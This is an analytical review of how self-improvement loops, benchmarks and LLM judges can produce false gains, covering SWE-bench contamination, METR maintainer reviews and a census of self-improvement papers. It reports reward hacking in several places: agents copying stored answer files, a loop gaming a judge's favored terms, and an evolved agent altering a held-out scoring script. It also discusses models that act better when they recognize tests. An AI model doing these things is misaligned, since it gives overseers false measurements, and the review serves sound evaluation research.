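*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a loop that rewrites a coding agent and keeps every version in an archive. Earlier systems based each edit on one failed task. This one also compares how one version behaved on different tasks, or how different versions handled the same task. The loop raised accuracy on 60 programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.2%, with the same Qwen model attempting the exercises throughout.

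The researchers then froze the agent and tested it on two benchmarks of changes to real software projects. It gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. An earlier method, HGM, had gained 27.1 points on the exercises from the same start, but its agent did no better than the starting version on the new benchmarks:

| Tasks | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
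|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises used by the loop | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Liu and colleagues used subsets of the two new benchmarks, and the reported percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per subset. HGM's loss on SWE-bench Pro would then be two tasks, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's gains would be six and eight tasks. If the runs being compared were independent, the standard errors of those gains would be about 7 and 9 points. Testing both agents on the same tasks probably makes the comparison more precise, but each result is weak evidence on its own. Limited computing resources also allowed only a few separate evolution runs, so agents from another run of either method might transfer better or worse.

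The gain grew when Liu and colleagues changed the model instead of the tasks. They evolved another agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where it gained 10.0 points with the Qwen model. With two DeepSeek models, the same code gained 16.7 and 30.0 points on those tasks. The transfer gap was negative, perhaps because the starting code suited the DeepSeek models badly and left more to repair. But the loop had used these same tasks, so any tailoring to them would have helped the new models too.

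### How to read a smaller gain

Partial transfer is common in these experiments, but the results can differ considerably. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gains on the two new benchmarks were less than a third of its gain on the exercises, but it still solved more tasks on both. HGM also had a large development gain, but its average over the two new benchmarks fell by about a point. A developer who wanted an agent for real software projects would have reason to keep the Mendel Gödel Machine and not HGM, although both development scores overstated the benefit.

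Comparing versions on the same outside benchmark, as in the tables above, is more useful than dividing the outside gain by the development gain. That ratio doesn't give the share of the improvement that carried over, because points on different benchmarks measure different things. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on the exercises and 10 on SWE-bench Pro, but its agent started at only 16.7% on SWE-bench Pro, so the smaller gain meant solving 60% more tasks. RRSI's agent for professional work had little room to improve on the loop's legal tasks, where it started at 89.4, so its larger gain elsewhere doesn't mean the changes worked better on unfamiliar tasks.

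Sometimes none of the gain carries over to new conditions. Chen and colleagues describe a robot loop that accepted a change only after it passed repeat trials, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had still never completed the task it was meant to learn. The program that checked whether the robot had reached an object accepted any position within a sphere around it, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the surface. Chen and colleagues chose this case, along with the RRSI and Mendel Gödel Machine cases in the same survey, because the scores diverged, so the cases do not show how often a loop's gains fail to transfer.

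### Shrinking gains over several rounds

Outside scores can also reveal when a loop has stopped making progress. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, trained a Qwen model to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the loop examined the model's mistakes on 3,000 feedback questions and prepared three sets of 10,000 training questions aimed at its weaknesses. It trained one candidate on each set and kept the best according to a separate selection set. The researchers tracked the result on seven outside benchmarks:

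| Round | Errors on 3,000 feedback questions | Average outside score | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,189 | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 983 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 803 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 640 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

Feedback errors fell by similar amounts each round, by 206 in the first and 163 in the last, while the gain on outside benchmarks almost disappeared. In round 3, scores fell on four of the seven benchmarks and rose on three, for an average gain of 0.38 points. That is well within the random variation Wang and colleagues measured in round 1 (a standard deviation of 1.40). Two other search strategies lost 1.1 and 1.8 points in round 3. But the main loop's model improved on two further test sets, by 1.4 and 4.0 points, so the last round may have brought some real benefit.

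The feedback questions were a poor guide to progress because the loop wrote its training questions to correct the mistakes it found on them. A developer counting corrected mistakes would have thought the loop was still improving almost as fast as at the start. The selection set was a better guide. The winning candidates scored 42.7, 45.1 and 46.0 on it, so gains there also slowed, from 2.4 points in round 2 to 1.0 in round 3.

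## Observations of benchmarks and judges in use

Developers who run self-improvement loops in their daily work seldom have a control run or a sealed test for comparison. Their reports can prove that a failure happens in practice, but they are weaker evidence of how often it happens and rarely isolate its cause.

### Search systems built with their own judge

A research field can behave like a loop without anyone having set one up. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes this for information retrieval, the study of search engines and of systems that find documents and write an answer from them. Researchers in the field rank competing systems by the relevance of their results. Human assessors used to judge relevance, but language models now do much of that work.

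Dietz calls the process a co-adaptation spiral. It runs as follows:

1. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on results from existing systems. The two produce similar rankings, so the field accepts the judge.
2. Developers build the same judge, or a similar one, into their systems, where it reorders search results, filters training data or labels new training examples.
3. As this practice spreads, the systems on the leaderboard stop resembling the ones on which researchers validated the judge.
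4. The judge now rewards systems partly for reproducing its own verdicts, so a system that people would rate lower can finish first.
5. Companies and researchers adopt the winners, and the next round starts with more systems built this way.

The improvements in step 2 are often real. When researchers used a judge called UMBRELA to reorder results that teams had submitted to a 2024 evaluation campaign, several systems scored higher with human assessors too. But systems can improve and still be ranked incorrectly. Suppose two systems start with equal scores. One team builds the judge into its system, which gains 3 points from human assessors and 10 from the judge. The other team uses an unrelated method and gains 5 points from both. Neither team's progress is self-confirming in the strict sense, but a leaderboard that uses the judge's scores ranks the first system higher even though human assessors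 rate the second one higher.

Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by the search words they contain. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, however bad those results were. She also points out that a judge can only reward qualities it can detect, so it may not be able to separate the best systems from the good ones, even if those systems don't use the judge.

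Panels of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts offer little lasting protection, because developers can build each into their systems too. A shorter version of the argument, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, makes an exception for human judgment because it stays outside the optimization. This is true only of new judgments, because developers can train on old human labels, as they do with reward models.

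There is better evidence for the separate steps than for the spiral. Some earlier experiments found that built-in judges improve systems, and others found that a judge becomes unreliable when it grades systems that use it. Dietz doesn't measure how far any current leaderboard has drifted from human assessments. She suggests it could help to test whether a judge can still tell better systems from the best once judges have helped to improve them all.

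### Months of automatic prompt changes

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives a rare account of such loops in production. Over several months, the loops rewrote instructions for agents that analyzed contracts and checked legal compliance, and for a judge that rated code. They used ten sets of 9 to 100 test cases. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalog has twelve entries, and sorts them into four classes. The table gives one example of each:

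| Class | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | A code library contained working passwords and silently discarded all errors | The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling |
| Faults in the scoring software | A rewrite deleted the judge's rubric, and the software recorded a 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's output | The average error against human scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the rewrite |
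| Wrong labels | An import bug marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant | The loop deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions |
| Reward hacking | Agents found stored files containing the expected answers and copied them | They passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files |

Only the first of these was a misjudgment by the judge. In the other three, the loop exploited or followed a fault in the software, labels or files around it, so a developer who tests only the judge would miss them.

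Another faulty test case exposed the copying. It required the agent to report the period at the end of an ordinary sentence as a fatal violation, which no agent would do if it had analyzed the sentence honestly. The agents passed it because they had read the answer. Across six sets of cases, runs with this exploit scored 100%, while runs without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A loop also found a weakness in one judge that nobody had pointed out. The judge favored explanations that used certain standard terms, so the loop instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding violations.

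Wahi then tried to repair the judge that rated code. It scored 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its scores with reference scores after each change to its prompt:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for one type of memory leak | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
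| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another type of leak | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it didn't alter the rubric's wording. Wahi argues that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric, but one that has to write its explanation first can't choose a score and then defend it.

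The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is slight. In a single run, the last round matched three more scores than the original rubric did. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match those experts labeled the other 39. As Wahi acknowledges, the table therefore mostly measures agreement with another model.

Tuning the judge also produced a false gain. The judge agreed with 80% of the human scores on the 15 directories used for tuning, but with only 51.9% of the scores on the full set. If the 15 were part of the full set, agreement on the rest was about 41%. The labels that came from a model may explain some of the drop.

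The loops sometimes worked. On the largest set, one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim that a gain generalized. The held-out gain is only two cases, however, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case.

This is one practitioner's report on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. All the models came from one family, and Wahi noticed the failures while pursuing other goals, so the catalog can't show which are most common. Automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds, which is the best indication of frequency. Six of those changes had passed another model's review and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

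### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Public benchmarks are reused on a much larger scale, by many companies over several years. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

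The first was that many tests reject correct solutions. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

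The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the description word for word. GPT-5 had been given the solution and could have revealed it in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

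Bad tests lower the score, while memorized solutions raise it. The audit proves that both faults exist, but it doesn't show how much either changes the score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 249 of the tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The engineers named weak tests, which accepted incomplete solutions, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Most of the other broken tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, had faults that would tend to make good solutions fail.

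If that quarter of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could score much above 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training, or the tasks may be less broken than the engineers thought.

### What maintainers think of code that passes

A benchmark with correct tests can still overstate how useful a model's code is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this in *Research Update* (2025) using 18 tasks from two large software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and found that none could be merged into the project without further work. They estimated that the four would each need another 26 minutes of human work on average, mostly to add tests and documentation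 and tidy the code.

In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 patches, or code changes, that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. They were not told who had written the patches. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

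Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores averaged 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

The 24-point gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates exaggerates progress only if it grows over time. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are weak evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance rates also rose, so at least some of the progress on this benchmark was real.

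The tests never measured style or documentation, so the gap doesn't prove that developers had tuned their models to the tests. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The study covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so its acceptance rates are out of date.

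### A benchmark graded by maintainers' rules

The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Each maintainer also tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and to write a good one that the criteria would wrongly reject.

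FrontierCode uses automatic tests to check whether code works and a language model to grade qualities such as readability. Another model adjusts the tests when a valid solution uses different names from the reference. The benchmark therefore measures more of what maintainers care about, but it risks judge errors that purely automatic tests avoid. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which limits contamination but prevents outsiders from examining them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

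Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks from more projects than version 1.1, with more essential requirements and larger changes. All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on the new version. The top two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, dropped by 9 and 10.5 points, to 45.5% and 42.8%. The other six dropped by 19 to 27 points.

The larger drops could mean that the six models owed more of their earlier scores to tuning on similar tasks, or that the new tasks are harder in ways the top two models handle better. Cognition changed the difficulty, the projects and the criteria together, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. To measure the effect of reuse, researchers need new items as similar as possible to the old ones.

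### Why ImageNet held up

Two studies from 2019 came close to that design, and both were reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But when one model had beaten another on the old images, its lead was usually larger on the new ones. Overfitting from a decade of reuse should have made such leads shrink. The researchers concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

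The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, covered more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants could submit solutions repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data. Their score on another part, hidden until the end, decided the winner. The two scores were close in most competitions, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

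The reassuring results are partly due to the size of the test sets. In the null loop described earlier, where no version is better than any other, 1,000 proposals produce a false gain of about 16 points on 100 questions. On the 50,000 images that ImageNet researchers used for testing, the same calculation gives about 0.7 points. Hu and Tang's controlled loops followed the same pattern, with severe inflation on 16 test items and modest inflation on 256.

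Other differences make automated loops more vulnerable. Kaggle participants saw only scores and could make only a few submissions a day, whereas many loops show the proposer the items it failed and can test hundreds of versions overnight. Wahi's agents searched a folder for the answers, which an image classifier can't do. Both studies scored answers against fixed labels, so they provide no evidence about judges.

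The older results therefore carry over to loops with a large test set, a hidden answer key and little feedback beyond the score. Even in those loops, they support the ranking of versions more than the scores, since scores were more than 10 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

AI companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does, and the model judging this can be the same one being measured. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure of this kind. It estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

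*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic used Claude to assess AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It rated more than 90% of the work as at least a collaboration with AI, and none as fully autonomous.

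The rater is also a Claude model, so it may share the first model's mistakes or favor Claude's work. But general leniency is unlikely to explain the rise. If Anthropic rated February's work the same way, the rater found that Claude led less than 1% of it, so it can't have been crediting Claude indiscriminately.

A change in the evidence is harder to rule out. If Claude now writes more of the records and messages, they may describe its contribution more fully or more favorably. The 26% also depends on where the scale separates collaborating from leading. A small change in how people work could move many tasks across that threshold, which would make the increase look more abrupt than it was.

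Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they could monitor such figures. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. This differs from the share of the work that Claude leads, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole any faster.

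METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure which to accept. METR's access therefore reduced the reliance on Claude's ratings of its own work, but the question remained unsettled and readers could not check the conclusions themselves.

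### Models that recognize tests

Measured improvements in behavior can also mislead because a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves well in 99% of cases when it suspects a test and in 90% when it doesn't. If the share of tests it recognizes rises from 50% to 90%, measured misbehavior falls from 5.5% to 1.9%, although the model would behave no better in ordinary use. A loop that selects for good behavior on tests could produce this result by favoring versions that recognize tests more often. New test items would not reveal the problem if the model recognized those too. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

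## A survey of what self-improvement papers report

Much of the evidence so far comes from researchers who were looking for false gains, so it doesn't show whether ordinary papers on self-improvement include the checks that would reveal one. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues counted how many do. Their census, completed in October 2026, describes what researchers report and doesn't measure how often loops fail.

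### Which papers they counted

The survey began with a search of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. By October 17, 2026, there were 173 such records, 106 of them posted since the start of September. A paper was eligible if its authors had run a loop that kept changes to an AI system, had tested the result and had claimed an improvement. Excluding surveys, theory, benchmarks and similar work left 114 papers, including some whose loops had failed. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and the other 24 use the phrase only to motivate their work. The counts below are for the 90 unless stated otherwise.

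### How reliable the coding is

A language-model assistant read each paper and coded 30 items, such as how many times the authors had run the loop. A human who couldn't see the assistant's answers then coded a random sample of 30 papers. The two gave the same answer for 97% of these papers when coding whether the authors had audited repeated runs, but for only 67% when coding whether the test tasks had played no part in selection. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for the first item and 0.36 for the second.

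A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the assistant, settled the 177 disagreements among 900 answers and sided with the human in 174. The assistant had overstated how many of the sampled papers ran a test on tasks that weren't used for selection. It counted 66%, but after the third reader's decisions the figure was 41%. It had also missed many null controls, which rerun a loop with its feedback removed or randomized. It found them in 7% of the papers, while the settled figure was 28%.

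Chen and colleagues clarified the rules and had the assistant recode the affected items, but no human checked most of the answers outside the sample. The final counts use the settled answers for the sample and the assistant's revised answers for the other papers. Of the 90 papers, 54 (60%) report a test on tasks that were not used for any selection. The share is 45% in the human-coded sample (10 of 22) and 65% in the other papers (44 of 68). Some of the difference may be chance, but the assistant's earlier errors also raised the share, so 60% is probably too high.

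### What the papers report

The right-hand column gives the settled answers for the 22 papers in the human-coded sample:

| What the authors report | All 90 papers | Human-coded sample of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A test beyond the development tasks, in some form | 81 (90%) | 17 (77%) |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 (60%) | 10 (45%) |
| Audits at several rounds or checkpoints | 39 (43%) | 10 (45%) |
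| A comparison with the same budget as the loop | 33 (37%) | 10 (45%) |
| Audits of two or more runs of the whole loop | 20 (22%) | 3 (14%) |
| A null control | 17 (19%) | 7 (32%) |

The first two rows differ by 27 papers. Of these, 14 also used the test tasks for selection, for example to choose which version to report. Five held out only part of the main result, and eight don't explain how the test tasks relate to the loop.

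Only 10 papers (11%) give development and audit scores for the same rounds, which is the most direct way to spot a self-confirming loop. 66 papers report only one run of the loop or don't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether a gain is dependable or came from a lucky run.

The checks a paper needs depend on what it claims. A paper that claims only that its final system is better than the one it started with can support that claim without rerunning the loop. Of the 45 papers that claim gains build up over rounds, only 27 report audits at several rounds or checkpoints. Of the 26 that claim the improvement procedure itself got better, only four compare an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with equal budgets.

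Chen and colleagues counted a check as absent if the paper didn't report it, so some authors may have run checks they never published. The search also missed work on similar loops that doesn't use the "self-improvement" label, including Zhou's experiments with self-grading models. To see whether the label mattered, they coded 20 well-known works selected by another survey, 18 of which their search hadn't found. Nine of the 20 report a test on tasks not used for selection, five report audits of repeated runs, and four report a comparison with an equal budget. The same weaknesses appear in well-known work outside the search, though 20 hand-picked works can't represent the whole field.

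### Who supplies the scores

In 34 of the 90 papers (38%), the development score includes a model judge or the system's own judgment. In 14, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those papers report no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

Independent graders are hardest to find for open-ended work, which makes up at least part of the main evaluation in 25 papers. For their audits, one of these papers used only human raters, four used only a model judge, and 15 combined different kinds of grader. The other five had no audit beyond the development tasks. The census records the kind of grader each paper used, but not whether that grader shared the development judge's errors. Some of the tests on tasks the loop had not used may therefore repeat the loop's own bias, as the theory of shared errors predicts.

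### Gains that the authors' own tests did not confirm

In 24 of the 114 eligible papers, the authors themselves report development gains that carried over only partly or not at all.

In 11 of them, the development score and the audit gave conflicting results for the same versions. These include RRSI's unrestricted loop, ECG-RSI, and a variant of R²Flow, a loop that revises an agent's skills. In the R²Flow variant, most of the accepted edits raised the training reward but lowered the score on held-out tasks.

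Five papers, including the Mendel Gödel Machine and Terminal-RSI, report a smaller gain in the audit or a gain that didn't extend to different tasks. Terminal-RSI trains agents to work at a command line. Further training left the score on one version of a benchmark unchanged but lowered scores on three other versions by 2.4 to 3.0 points.

In seven papers, the audit confirmed a gain that later reversed or didn't recur in other runs. DataFoundry, which prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. In the remaining paper, an evolved research agent had compromised the audit by altering a held-out scoring script.

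Six of the 24 cases concern a baseline, a rejected candidate or a variant, not the method the authors propose.

These cases can't be turned into a failure rate. Of the 90 papers, 22 report that the development score and the audit diverged, 4 report that they agreed, and 64 don't give enough information to compare them. Those 64 could contain many false gains or very few. Divergences make up 85% of the 26 comparable papers, but that share may be too high as an estimate for all loops. Authors who notice a divergence have a reason to publish both scores, while authors who find agreement may publish only the final result. The coding is also uncertain, since the assistant and the human agreed on this item for only 70% of the sample.

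### The robot that parked at the edge of its test

One of the 24 cases is the robot loop mentioned earlier, which ran for 123 rounds without completing its main task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), OpenAI models wrote and revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The robot had to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps.

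One cause was the spherical reach check that the robot had learned to exploit. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimeter of the sphere's radius, but the arm couldn't reach the object in the grasps that followed.

The acceptance tests had other weaknesses. They compared the old and new code in fresh scenes, but when Wang repeated the trials that had given different results, nearly half the differences disappeared. The loop also accepted about two dozen changes for fixing failures the model had already seen. The old code did so well in the fresh scenes that the test required no improvement there.

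Some accepted changes were real improvements but made almost no difference to the whole task. If a change affects only one step, the gain in task success is

chance of reaching the step × gain in the step's success rate × chance of completing the rest.

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of attempts and completes the task after 10% of successful grasps. Raising the grasp's success rate from 40% to 80% then raises the overall success rate by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points, which is one extra success in 500 attempts. In round 118, the loop found a better grasp that won repeated comparisons in unseen scenes, but the robot didn't complete any task in the remaining five rounds.

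The faulty reach check can't explain the whole failure. In the last 20 rounds, the robot failed in three of the four fridge scenes before it had to reach for anything, because its vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. People also made 113 repairs to the testing software and other parts of the loop's fixed framework, about two for every change the loop accepted. The experiment was a single run without a control, so Wang could identify the faults but not measure how much each contributed.

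### The prover and its own grader

Two more cases in the census paper, not among the 24, show how much a reported gain can depend on the grader or on a single test run. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the first case, describes a loop that improves its judges along with the systems they grade. It keeps one judge fixed for a period, and a new judge can replace it only by scoring better on a fixed set of examples with human or other objective labels. After a replacement, the loop discards all scores that depended on the old judge. These rules make the judges comparable with one another, but they don't check the new work that each judge grades.

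In one test, an evolved prover, an agent that writes mathematical proofs, attempted 20 Olympiad problems. Three model graders, one of which had evolved alongside it, scored its proofs from 0 to 7. It averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. Without the evolved grader's scores, the evolved prover no longer had an advantage, averaging 4.03 to the other prover's 4.08.

These averages imply that the evolved grader gave its own prover about 4.9 and the human-designed prover about 4.05. It gave full marks to 12 of the evolved prover's 20 proofs, while the other two graders did so for 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of the human-designed prover's proofs.

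Neither comparison shows which prover is better. The evolved grader may have been right, since it matched human marks better than the other graders did on a separate set of proofs. But the loop had selected the prover using scores from its own graders, so accuracy on other people's proofs is weak evidence that the grader scored this prover correctly. Settling that would require human marks for these 20 proofs. The reported standard errors, about 0.4, are also too small because they treat three grades of the same proof as independent.

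Iacob and colleagues also ran a loop that wrote research papers for a single, fixed reviewer model to judge. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, although its decisions on human-written papers matched the actual decisions only about 78% of the time. No human reviewed the generated papers, so it is unclear how much of the rise in acceptance came from better papers.

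### The luck of the first evaluation

The other case shows selection noise in a loop that made large real gains. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude agents trained a small Qwen model for 104 hours and evaluated 174 versions on six development tasks. The agents noticed that high scores tended to drop when they repeated an evaluation, so they retested 23 of their best versions. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference over all 23 was 0.4 points, and the largest was 1.1.

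The highest single score in the search was 66.9, while the version the agents submitted averaged 66.1 over three evaluations. That difference is small compared with the total gain, from 16.1 to 66.1, but it is enough to change the result of a comparison with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model, which scored 66.4.

Repeating an evaluation on the same questions shows how much chance in the model's answers affects the score, but not how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. Zhou and colleagues therefore also used a held-out suite that the agents didn't know existed, with different questions testing the same six abilities. On this suite, the submitted model scored 46.7, the base model 8.7 and Qwen's own version 48.0. The agents had closed 99% of the gap between the base model and Qwen's version on the development tasks and 97% on the held-out ones, so nearly all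 of the gain carried over to the new questions. However, this was a single campaign in which the agents shared their work, so the similar scores of their four final models don't independently confirm the result.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless classify *Athanor* as only partly separating its tests from development, presumably because its main results include the development score. A paper can therefore contain a sound held-out test even if it falls outside the census's strict category.

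## Methods for telling a real gain from a false one

A check that exposes one kind of false gain can miss another. Testing on new items can show that a version won by luck, but not that the judge overrates it. Developers therefore have to match the check to the problem they suspect: selection noise, a transfer gap, judge error, or an audit grader that shares the judge's faults.

### Auditing the gain on unused items

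The simplest check for selection noise is to score the starting version and the current one on items the loop has never used. Hu and Tang did this with 64 new items for loops that selected candidates using 16. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that such a loop uses to score four candidates a round for 20 rounds.

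An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains that developers want to confirm. How many items they need depends on the true gain, *Δ*, and on *q*, the share of items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference between the versions on a single item is +1, 0 or −1, with a variance of *q* − *Δ*². For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the audit needs about

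*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*q* − *Δ*²) / *Δ*²

items, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the new version is truly 5 points better and the versions differ on 10% of items, *n* is 7.84 × 0.0975/0.0025, or about 310. On those 310 items, the new version would win about 23 and the old one about 8. Smaller gains need far more items:

| True gain | Items needed if the versions differ on 10% | Items needed if they differ on 20% |
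|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,910 |

These figures assume that both versions answer the same items. If each version answered a separate set and accuracy were near 50%, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 1,560 items per version.

A loop's own records can provide a rougher correction without collecting more data. Hu and Tang used these records to estimate how much of each winner's lead was real, then reduced the reported gains accordingly. Over 151 runs with 16 selection items, this removed most of the average overstatement, but the average error for individual models and tasks still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

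Chen and colleagues point out that each use of the audit set to choose between versions gives the developer another score from which to pick the highest. Duplicate questions are another risk. Hu and Tang separated their items by identifier but later found that 12 question texts in one held-out set also appeared in the pool the loops drew from. Removing these duplicates hardly changed the results.

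### Measuring what happens when nothing improves

A developer also needs to know how large a gain the evaluation can show by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluation on copies of Qwen3-8B that had trained on their own answers and on a copy without further training. Any gain by the latter had to be an artifact, so its results served as a measured null, a record of the gains that appear when the model hasn't changed.

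The researchers tracked which mathematics problems a model gained or lost, instead of its average accuracy. They found seven mistakes that would have led them to false conclusions:

| Mistake | False conclusion | Control that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each problem by a single answer | An untrained model lost 9 of 200 problems and gained 6 | Estimating the success rate from 128 answers |
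| Counting one success in 128 attempts as a new ability | Self-training taught the model problems it couldn't solve before | Applying the same count to the untrained model |
| Keeping a fixed limit on answer length | Training on a stronger model's answers did the most damage | Recording how many answers hit the limit (16.5% before, 65.3% after) |
| Testing too few problems | Two training methods did equally well | Calculating the required number in advance |
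| Training only once | One self-training method did less damage than another | Training at least three times |
| Using ten prompts to test safety | Self-training made refusals of harmful requests 10 points rarer | Using 50 prompts |
| Measuring the null only once | Requiring two successes eliminates false discoveries | Using every available evaluation of the untrained model |

The untrained model's answers changed partly because the server processed requests in batches. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, the number of problems with a changed verdict fell from 16 of 200 to 4.

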